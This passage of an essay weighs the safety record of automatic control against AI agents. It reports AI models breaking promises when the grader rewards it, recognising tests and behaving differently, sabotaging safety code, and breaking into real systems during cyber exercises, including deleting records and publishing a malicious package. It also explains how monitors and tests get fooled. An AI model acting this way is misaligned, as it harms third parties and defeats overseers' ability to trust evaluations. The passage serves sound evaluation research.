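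The lack of incidents among controllers that could not resist is therefore weak evidence about a planner that can. It would be stronger evidence if some controllers had been able to resist and had not done so.

Industrial planners do, however, use all the freedom they have. A plant is often most profitable when it runs right at several of its limits, and Qin and Badgwell explain that companies buy predictive control largely to operate closer to those limits without crossing them. In one early application, a controller on a distillation column reportedly brought in $150,000 a year by increasing the flow of a light product. The owners wanted this, and it is safe because engineers have written down the limits that matter. A planner that did the same with an incomplete list would push just as hard against any limit that was left out. Engineers can write a nearly complete list for a refinery,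 but a list for an agent that deals with people would have to include most of what those people care about.

Industrial experience is still evidence that planning is not dangerous in itself. Planners with narrow models, fixed sets of actions and short horizons have run for decades, and some learned systems keep the same restrictions. Luo and colleagues' cooling controller, for example, could change only a fixed list of settings, and its model did not represent the buildings' managers, just as a refinery controller's model does not represent the refinery's operators. Developers of AI agents could copy these restrictions for many jobs, though each restriction removes some of the flexibility that makes people want an agent instead of a controller.

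## Systems that model the people who test and supervise them

An inspector can check a thermostat by warming its sensor with a hand. The thermostat turns the heating down as it would in a warm room, because it registers only temperature and has no information about the inspector. Valve tests are informative for the same reason. A valve that sticks one time in five does so whether or not anyone is watching, so it has only about a 1% chance of closing properly in 20 consecutive bench tests.

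A test still has to match the conditions of use, since a valve may close smoothly when cold and stick when hot. But the only differences that matter are physical ones that affect how the valve moves, such as heat, pressure and dirt. Engineers can list and reproduce these.

If an AI agent behaves differently when it believes someone is grading it, any detail that distinguishes a test from real work could change the result, even one that has no bearing on the task, such as a customer's name that looks invented. (A belief here is information that affects what a system does, and it doesn't require consciousness.) The test would be as good as a test of a valve if the agent's inputs were just like those in real use, but nobody can list all the details that might give a test away.

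### Two copies of a model with opposite beliefs

A reward-seeking model behaves just like one with the intended goal as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what models believe about the grader.

The simplest way to do this would be to state the grader's preferences in the model's instructions. But a capable model may disbelieve the statement or think it is a test. In one transcript, a model decided to follow the users' preference rather than the grader's because it expected graders to reward that choice.

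The researchers therefore trained the beliefs into the models. They had a language model write thousands of documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers, set in a world where the belief was true. They then trained the model under study to predict this text, much as in pretraining. The documents described what graders and other parties prefer but never how AI models respond, so the model could not copy a behaviour it had read about.

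Changing one belief would not have been enough. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain style of code might infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. The documents therefore gave the grader and another party, such as the developer, opposite preferences. One copy of the model learned that the grader wants some behaviour $f$ and the developer does not, while a second copy learned the reverse. If $R$ is the share of attempts in which a copy shows the behaviour, the measure is

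$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{developer does not}) - R(\text{developer wants } f,\ \text{grader does not}).$$

A positive result means that the model tends to side with the grader.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three versions. On three other sets of tasks, it did so for two versions, but the one trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader when the preferences of users and the grader conflicted. The researchers think this version had learned its role less well, and the original model already favoured the grader. That explanation is plausible, but it is a reason to trust changes in the measure more than its value for any single model.

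### A promise to a supervisor

The main experiments used checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different stages of training. They came from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. The first experiments involved choices of coding style with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The results changed comparatively little between checkpoints when the conflict was between two of those other parties. The trend towards the grader was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

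Another experiment tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then making it choose between keeping the promise and completing a programming task. The table shows the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion and leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants completion | Difference |
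|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the column where the grader rewards honesty, broken promises fell from 24% to 9%, so an evaluator who saw only that column would conclude that training had made the model more honest. In the other column, the model became less honest. The late checkpoint was most honest when it had learned that its developer's leadership preferred completing the task to being honest, so deference to the developer does not explain its good behaviour.

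In a second task, the model could succeed by falsifying figures in a regulatory report. The difference was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests by editing the tests. On one question of coding style, the average shift towards the grader was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned this kind of cheating, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit tests.

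None of these figures is an estimate of how often a released model breaks promises. OpenAI did not release these checkpoints, and safety training might have changed the results. All the o3 checkpoints came from a single training run. The researchers instilled false beliefs and chose short tasks that force a conflict. The extra training may also have had side effects. For example, after training on either set of documents, the early checkpoint broke its promise less often than before, perhaps because both sets drew attention to honesty.

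The measure also can't show why a model follows the grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, or seek it to protect some other goal from being trained away. The experiments do support the conclusion that training for capability alone can make a model's honesty depend on what it believes the grader rewards. There is no equivalent experiment for a valve or a thermostat, because neither has beliefs about its inspector that could be changed.

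### How often models recognise tests

The o3 experiments changed beliefs about what a grader rewards. A model may also have beliefs about whether it is being graded. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 language models 413 records of tests mixed with 333 records of real use. It asked each model up to five questions about each record, such as whether the conversation had arisen naturally or looked planned. A record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

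Each result is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models' AUROCs were between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best within each of the three commercial families.

These scores measure how well models can recognise a test when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, since a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to notice one on its own. They also found that the scores depended partly on which model had written the replies in the records of real use. Every model tested judged conversations with Claude models to be more realistic than conversations with GPT or Gemini models.

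Developers and outside evaluators also count how often a model mentions being tested in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests by Apollo Research, which placed a near-final version of Astra in six environments designed to draw out deception and sabotage. Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the high setting.

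In one of the same tests, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because Astra recognised so many tests and Apollo had only three days for testing. OpenAI similarly suggests that if a model reasons about its grading during a test, the test should be treated as if the model had seen the questions in training.

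A newer model can recognize tests more often while mentioning them less. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on two versions of Claude. When the institute asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Spontaneous mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% with Opus 4.5 to 2.3% with Opus 4.6, so an evaluator who counted only those mentions would have thought the newer model was less aware of being tested.

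Measurements inside the networks also show that models can distinguish tests from real use without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes like those used on the Sokoban network could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 recognized tests and reasoned about grading at significant rates, and that this was "not always verbalized".

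Test recognition seems to be increasing. OpenAI reported more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) therefore assumes that future Astra models will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course. This assumption goes beyond the measurements, but it is a useful extreme case for calculations.

### What 20 clean tests show

Suppose an evaluator gives a 10% probability to the hypothesis that a model misbehaves whenever it does not recognise a test, and 90% to the hypothesis that it never misbehaves. If the first hypothesis is true, the model recognises each test with probability $r$, independently of the others. It then passes $n$ tests only if it recognises all of them, which has probability $r^n$. A model that never misbehaves always passes. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the bad hypothesis after $n$ clean tests is

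$$\frac{0.1\,r^n}{0.1\,r^n+0.9}.$$

If the model recognises every test ($r=1$), the probability of the bad hypothesis stays at 10% however many tests the model passes. If $r=0.9$, the chance of passing 20 tests is about 0.12, and the probability of the bad hypothesis falls to about 1.3%. It falls only to 8.3% if $r=0.99$, but to about one in ten million if $r=0.5$. Clean tests can therefore be strong evidence against the bad hypothesis even if the model recognises half or more of them, as long as it misses some.

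The assumption of independence makes this too optimistic. Tests in one collection often share software and a writing style, so a cue that reveals one test may reveal them all. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model has learned such a cue and recognises every test, and a 50% chance that it recognises each test independently with probability 0.8. The average recognition rate is still 0.9, but 20 clean tests now lower the probability of the bad hypothesis only to about 5.3%. Thousands more tests from the same collection would barely lower it further. Adding a few tests written by different people using different software would be much more useful.

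The bad hypothesis is also unusually easy to refute, because under it the model misbehaves every time it fails to recognise a test. If it misbehaved in only 1% of those cases, 20 clean tests with $r=0.9$ would lower the probability only to 9.8%, and reaching 1.3% would take about 2,100 tests. Rare faults in valves also take many trials to find, but recognition means that about ten times as many tests are needed here, since only one test in ten can reveal the fault.

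None of the published rates can directly replace $r$. Astra's 50.6% counts only the cases where it wrote down that it recognized a test, so the true figure for those tests may be higher. The AUROC scores come from models asked directly about a finished record, and a model in the middle of a task may not be considering whether it is being tested. A model that can't reliably distinguish tests from real use also faces a trade-off. If it treats every doubtful case as a test, it will pass more tests, but it will also behave well in much of its real work.

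### Volkswagen's emissions software

A controller with no learned beliefs can also behave differently under test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche installed software on certain diesel vehicles that detected emissions testing and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. The cars met the standard in the laboratory, but in normal driving they emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level.

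The regulators' first allegations, in September 2015, covered four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015) counts about 482,000 cars. Laboratory tests of these cars had the same weakness as tests of a model with $r=1$, because no number of clean results could have distinguished the cars from ones that were clean on the road.

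So recognising a test and behaving better during it is not new, and the Volkswagen case counts against the claim that tests of ordinary controllers can always be trusted. But the behaviour had a different origin there, because Volkswagen's software detected tests only because engineers wrote it to. US law already prohibited such "defeat devices". Most thermostats and autopilots have no test detector because nobody had a reason to write one. How often ordinary machines cheat on tests depends on how often people decide to make them do so, and regulators can make that rarer with inspections and penalties.

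An AI developer can be honest and still end up with a model whose behaviour depends on the grader. Nobody wrote a rule telling the o3 checkpoints to break promises when the grader would approve, and Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which o3's reasoning about graders emerged from capability training alone. Penalties for fraud would not prevent this, and an inspector would find no incriminating line of code.

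"Untaught" is a slight exaggeration, however. Developers choose to reward whatever the grader scores highly, and models can learn about AI testing from their training text. Both make reliance on the grader more likely, even when no one intends it. Goal misgeneralization is similar in that the designer also creates the training pressure without choosing the result.

A second difference is the range of cues that can reveal a test. Volkswagen's software had to recognise an official laboratory procedure. NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015) reports that the agency responded by no longer relying only on laboratory tests. A drive on an ordinary road lacks the features of the laboratory procedure, so the software would not recognise it as a test. A language model can pick up on wording, file contents or an implausible sequence of events, and removing one of these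 cues leaves the others.

The main novelty, therefore, is that test detection can arise without anyone deciding to produce it, and from cues that nobody has listed. This makes the record of past automation a weaker guide, because a low rate of test detection among past controllers reflects their builders' choices and can't be used to estimate how often training will produce it.

### Measuring and reducing recognition

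AI developers have a remedy similar to the EPA's, which is to build tests from real use. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own employees' coding work, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had the new model continue from there with simulated tools. Astra showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of these cases, far below the rates in Apollo's environments, though the tasks were so different that the comparison is rough. The rate was 0.76% in the original work, which came from several models. When another model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

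This approach also allows a direct check on whether models get good results because they recognise tests. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had shown signs of recognising a test, the reduction was about 57%. It should have been smaller if Astra's improvement had come from the tasks where it wrote about being tested. The check can't rule out recognition that neither model wrote down, but it is better evidence than the 53% figure alone.

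Recognising a test also does not necessarily mean that a model is hiding anything. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Claude Sonnet 4.5 telling its testers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." A model planning to deceive its testers would have little reason to tell them this. People recognise exams and driving tests without being dishonest. A system that can work out what is going on around it will probably recognise some tests too, and developers would not want to remove that ability altogether.

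Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites experiments in which researchers strengthened or weakened models' internal representation of being tested. This changed safety-related behaviour, but by different amounts and in different directions depending on the model. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may be less careful because it expects no real harm. The UK AI Security Institute saw Astra attack targets outside its assignment in simulated cybersecurity exercises, but could not tell how much Astra's suspicion that they were simulated had influenced it. If Astra attacks only when it correctly judges the targets to be fake, the results overstate the danger. But the institute also noted that other developers' models had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before behaving similarly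 in actual incidents.

The reply is therefore right that recognition is not itself misconduct, and the 10% in the calculation should fall if experiments show that a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. The o3 checkpoints are a reason not to assume this without such experiments. Training a model to stop mentioning tests would also lower the most convenient measure of recognition, but might not reduce recognition itself.

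Asking models directly relies on them to answer honestly, and Li and colleagues say that neither they nor earlier researchers have tested that assumption. Probes don't depend on a model's answers, but they require access to its internal activity, which outside researchers don't have for the leading commercial models.

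## Generality and transfer between domains

Even if testing didn't change how a model behaved, evaluators would still have to decide which situations to test. For an autopilot, they can work this out from its short list of inputs and outputs. A system's operating envelope is the range of conditions in which engineers designed and tested it to work.

A narrow machine can also do only limited damage. A faulty autopilot can crash the aircraft into whatever is beneath it, but it cannot sell shares or delete a hospital's records, because it is not connected to the systems that do those things. If $p$ is the probability of a failure and $L$ is the loss in the worst one, the expected loss is at most $pL$. An insurer could estimate $p$ from past failures and $L$ from the design, and so set a premium without imagining every way the autopilot might fail.

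Rare, large losses are harder to rule out for an agent whose skills carry over to tasks nobody listed. Suppose a company logs 10,000 tasks and finds that its agent got 1% of them wrong, at a cost of 50 dollars each, or an average of 50 cents per task. Suppose also that one task in 100,000 leads to a loss of 10 million dollars. This adds 100 dollars to the average cost of a task, 200 times as much as all the ordinary failures, yet there is about a 90% chance that the log contains no such case. An engineer can rule out a loss like this for an autopilot by checking what it is connected to, but doing so for the agent would require knowing everything it can reach and everything it could do there.

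### Four scales of agency

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe agents on four scales, each from 0 to 5. Autonomy is how much a system does without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much the system can change its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are, so the same degree of control scores higher in the physical world than in a simulation. Goal complexity rises from a single direct aim to many subgoals that the system must balance and prioritize. Generality runs from one task (level 1), through a family of related tasks (level 2) and several domains that need different abilities (level 3), to every cognitive task people do (level 5).

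| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The car scores higher than the Claude agent on autonomy and efficacy, the same on goal complexity, and lower only on generality. Efficacy does not separate AI from older controllers either. By Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's rules, a thermostat would score 3 on efficacy, the same as Claude with tools, because it has a small effect on the physical world without a person in between.

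Generality can make an AI agent more worrying than a self-driving car. The car only drives, so anyone can compare its accident figures with those of human drivers on the same roads. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think specialised agents can cause serious trouble in their own domains but are unlikely to affect many sectors at once. General agents may carry risks from one system to another, or behave unexpectedly in unforeseen contexts.

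They also warn that one model's scores can vary hugely with its tools and surroundings. An autopilot stays in the type of aircraft its engineers tested it in, but a customer can give a model new tools after its safety tests. The results of those tests apply, at best, to the model with the tools it had when it was tested.

### How broad current agents are

The Claude model in the table dates from 2024, and agents have since become much better at varied work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers, had already completed. The projects cover 23 categories of work, including architecture, game development and data analysis. Each has a written brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost 200 dollars. Human graders compare an agent's work with the professional's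 and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November.

The index leaves out projects that need physical work, conversation with other people or a long wait to see the result. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that tasks in this and similar tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean an agent could take over a whole job.

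Tests by the research group Epoch AI come closer to a whole job, because they use work that its own staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

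*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a failure in an earlier round of the same tests. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models. The agents generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding, than at work that needed judgement. Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt.

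Models also show wide but uneven ability on other tests. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 professional tasks in 55 sub-industries, and the best model passes 45.9% of them. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) covers eleven expert domains, from chip design to law, and the best model scored 12%.

These scores measure how often an agent does a job well, but an agent can also cause harm by doing a job badly. A cooling controller can't change a company's accounts, whereas an agent with access to them can try to correct them and introduce errors. Low scores are reassuring about harms that would take a long run of successes, because an incompetent agent can't cause them. The risk of simpler accidents depends on how many kinds of task an agent can attempt, which is more than the number it can do to a professional standard.

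### Faults that spread to unrelated tasks

A model can carry a fault learned in one domain into another. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on a small set of 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It did so about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original model never did.

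According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear in two control experiments, where Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Insecure code was therefore not enough by itself, and it seems to matter whether the answer harms the person who asked.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. One model fine-tuned on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misbehaviour than obviously wrong advice. The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning, where the only feedback is a number. A number could hardly describe a whole malicious character, so Wang and colleagues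 suspect that training activates something the model already contains.

To look for it, they broke down GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million components, or features, and looked for those that had become more active after the bad training. They then tested whether these features affected behaviour, using the operation

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v,$$

where $h$ is the model's internal activity, $v$ is the direction that corresponds to a feature and $\alpha$ sets how strongly to push. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", had the clearest effect. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the badly trained models suppressed them.

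Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced persona features in four open models back to a sample of a million web documents. The best-matching documents told recurring stories about villains and domination. Steering single features made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds that researchers can extract the relevant directions before any bad training, which makes it more likely that these directions are a cause of misalignment and not just a symptom.

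*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead describes the effect as an erosion of safety training. That can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues saw about as much misbehaviour after fine-tuning a model that had never had safety training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that models become worse at keeping different characters apart. To distinguish this from a simple shift towards a harmful character, it suggests training a model on harmful data while preserving its ability to play distinct characters, then checking whether the assistant still turns harmful.

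A developer might also teach a model a bad habit by accident. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real Anthropic training tasks that it could pass by cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in tests that didn't involve cheating for a score. When they asked it to help with code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

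Wang and colleagues found a milder effect in models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks. These models deceived people and undermined oversight more often, but did not become broadly malicious. Text written by people, rather than bad examples generated by a model, had a broad effect only in models that were already slightly misaligned or had become slightly incoherent. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the data and the model.

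Good behaviour can also spread between domains. About 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misbehaviour caused by training on insecure code, and Wang and colleagues found that the examples could come from an unrelated subject. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, however, safety training on chat conversations improved the model's behaviour in chat but left much of the misbehaviour in agent tasks. Inoculation prompting, in this case telling the model that cheating was acceptable, worked better. The model still cheated, but the misbehaviour spread much less to other tasks.

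Fine-tuning a model in one domain can change its behavior in others, and feedback controllers have no close equivalent. If an engineer sets the gain too high in a heating loop, the room's temperature oscillates, but the fire alarm doesn't become less reliable. The engineer can therefore check each loop for its own faults. A developer who fine-tunes a model to write code and then tests only its code could miss the most serious effect of the training.

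### One model serving many users

A fault in a widely used model also affects all its users at once. Suppose that 10,000 companies each run a controller that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any day. If the failures are independent, about 10 controllers fail each day, and a day with more than 30 failures is extremely unlikely. Now suppose the companies all use one model with a flaw that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being triggered on any day. The average is still 10 failures a day, but on any given day either all 10,000 controllers fail or none do. There is a 69% chance that a year passes without a failure, so a clean record is much weaker evidence of reliability than it seems.

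Engineers met this problem long before AI, in systems that carry a spare. If each of two units fails with probability $p$ and their failures are independent, both fail with probability $p^2$. If a fraction $\beta$ of each unit's failures come from a cause they share, the probability is roughly

$$\beta p + \left((1-\beta)p\right)^2.$$

If each unit's probability of failure $p$ is 1 in 1,000, two independent units fail together one time in a million. If 5% of failures have a shared cause, the probability that both fail rises to about 1 in 20,000. A third identical unit would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable it too.

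The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, had two guidance units running the same software, which engineers had carried over from Ariane 4. The software had worked well in Ariane 4's flight conditions, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, and a number in the software became too large for the space reserved for it. The backup and main units both shut down within a fraction of a second, and the rocket broke up less than a minute into its flight.

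Correlated failure alone is therefore no reason to discard the automation record, which includes both correlated failures and a method for estimating them. But AI may increase $\beta$. If a company uses a second copy of a model to check the first, the two have identical parameters. Buying the checker from another developer should help, but perhaps less than hoped. Vetter and colleagues found that bad training amplified similar features in four different models, and developers train their models on much of the same web text.

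AI also widens the range of users who share a fault. An error in an autothrottle affects aircraft of the same type, whereas an error in a language model could affect a bank, a hospital and a software company at the same time. But the developer can correct the model for everyone at once, which is far quicker than replacing a part in thousands of aircraft.

### Four exercises that reached real systems

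Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' computer systems without permission. In each case, a model was doing a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. As usual in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that come with released versions.

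An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after trying and failing to abort its task. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the similarly named fictional target, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into accounts unrelated to the exercise, but stopped when it realised they were real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model then entered a security company's database.

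Anthropic found the first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a model might have been able to reach the internet. TechSpot reports that they involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. The rate at which models attack real systems they can reach may be higher, because many of the runs may have had no connection. The fourth incident was discovered later, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

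### A misconfigured test bench or an unbounded system

The incidents can look like an ordinary testing mistake. If a technician connected a test-bench autopilot to a real aircraft's controls and it moved the rudder, nobody would blame the autopilot. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, calls an earlier incident at OpenAI "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and draws the same lesson from these incidents. Anthropic at first described them as closer to operational failures, and still believes proper isolation from the internet would have prevented them.

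However, Anthropic's July account relied on the models' written reasoning, in which they kept calling the internet a simulation. In September the company concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. Its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 exercise with clearer signs that the surroundings were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but continued in much the same way, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same computer output without the preceding history, those copies were much more likely to recognise that it came from a real system.

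Anthropic now attributes the incidents to the models' recklessness in pursuing the task and their tendency to read evidence in a way that favoured carrying on. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. It was much less likely to attack when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

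According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet during separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had given it internet access deliberately, so this case is harder to attribute to a mistake in the test setup.

The two explanations are compatible, because the configuration mistake explains how the models got out and their generality explains why so much happened afterwards. An autopilot on a miswired test bench can move only the control surfaces it is connected to. Mythos 5 tried to pay for a service it needed, failed, and found a free alternative, and nobody had planned any of this as part of the exercise. The record of human error can help estimate how often technicians leave a connection open, but not what a general agent will do with one.

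These incidents are only limited evidence of transfer between domains, though, because the models had been instructed to break into a computer. The range of targets had no effective limit, but the models were still doing the type of task that the exercise's designers had chosen. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide their actions, and it does not consider this a new kind of misalignment.

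### Computers were already general

One objection to the whole argument is that engineers have worked with general machines for decades. A computer can run any program, and the same chip could control an aircraft or trade shares. If generality made failure records useless, the failure records for computers would always have been useless.

The generality of a chip is no cause for alarm. For most of the history of general-purpose chips, a person wrote or chose a separate program for each job, and each program had its own operating envelope. Autopilot software can't trade shares, even if its chip could run software that does. An AI agent takes a sentence from the user in place of a program and works out the steps as it goes, so engineers have no separate program to test before the job begins.

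In November 1988, a program by the student Robert Morris copied itself to thousands of computers on the early internet, spreading much faster than he had intended. This is fair evidence for the continuum view, because nobody had set limits on how far the program could reach. But the program used a few methods that Morris had written into it, so engineers could block those methods once they had found them. This defence is less effective against an agent that can look for other methods.

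### Whether permissions can restore an envelope

Developers can also impose an operating envelope on an agent by removing tools, isolating it from the internet or requiring a person to approve certain actions. A fixed list of settings similarly limited Luo and colleagues' cooling controller. Anthropic estimates that the safeguards on its released Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents the company studied in depth.

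*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes setting limits inside the model as well. A probe would measure how persistently the model was pursuing its goal or how independently it was operating. Software would then raise or lower the model's internal activity, much as Wang and colleagues did with the toxic persona, until the measurement reached a target. Regulators could require low targets in sensitive industries. In effect, a feedback controller would regulate the agent, with a setpoint that people could read and change. Boddy and Joseph have not yet tested the idea, and it would fail if the probe measured the wrong thing.

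An autopilot can't trade shares unless an engineer builds the link. An agent on a networked computer can already reach a great deal, so its limits depend on someone setting permissions correctly and closing each route it shouldn't use. In the four incidents, the instructions included a limit that the network did not enforce.

Monitoring an agent can fail too. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it judged from that reasoning that the surroundings were simulated. The monitor relied on the same biased account as the agent, much like a backup that shares a fault with the main unit. Anthropic's real-time blocking monitors did catch such behaviour reliably.

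The model's own behaviour therefore still matters when permissions are in place. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Suppose one run in 10,000 has an open connection by mistake and presents the same opportunity. A million runs would then produce about 80 harmful actions by Mythos 5, or about 30 by either newer model. Making the mistake ten times rarer would cut those figures to 8 and 3. The 30% is uncertain because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

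Customers will want to loosen any restrictions that make an agent less useful. If a job requires only a few actions, as cooling a building does, tight restrictions barely reduce the agent's usefulness and can make its limits nearly as clear as an ordinary controller's. But a job such as running a company's purchasing requires permission to send messages and spend money, which will often allow harmful actions as well as useful ones.

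## The safety record of automatic control

Engineers were limiting what automatic machines could do long before anyone built an AI agent, and in some industries people have counted the accidents that still happened. The data are good for airliners, sparse for factory robots and almost non-existent for automated trading.

### Airliners

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 645 fatal accidents in about 998 million departures since 1959, or roughly one for every 1.5 million departures. Of these accidents, 31 happened between 2016 and 2025, when the fatal accident rate was 60% lower than in the decade before.

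Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) groups jets into generations by their technology. The third, from 1980, introduced electronic displays and computers that manage the route. The fourth, from 1988, introduced fly-by-wire, in which a computer relays the pilot's commands to the control surfaces and limits those that would, for example, stall the aircraft. Over the past ten years, third-generation jets had 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights and fourth-generation jets had 0.04.

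The computers may not explain the whole difference. Fourth-generation jets are newer designs in other ways too, and Airbus, whose aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025, has an interest in the comparison. The figures for loss of control in flight, which limits on pilots' commands exist to prevent, are better evidence of the computers' effect. Airbus' *Accident Rates* puts the rate of fatal accidents of this type 91% lower in the fourth generation than in the third.

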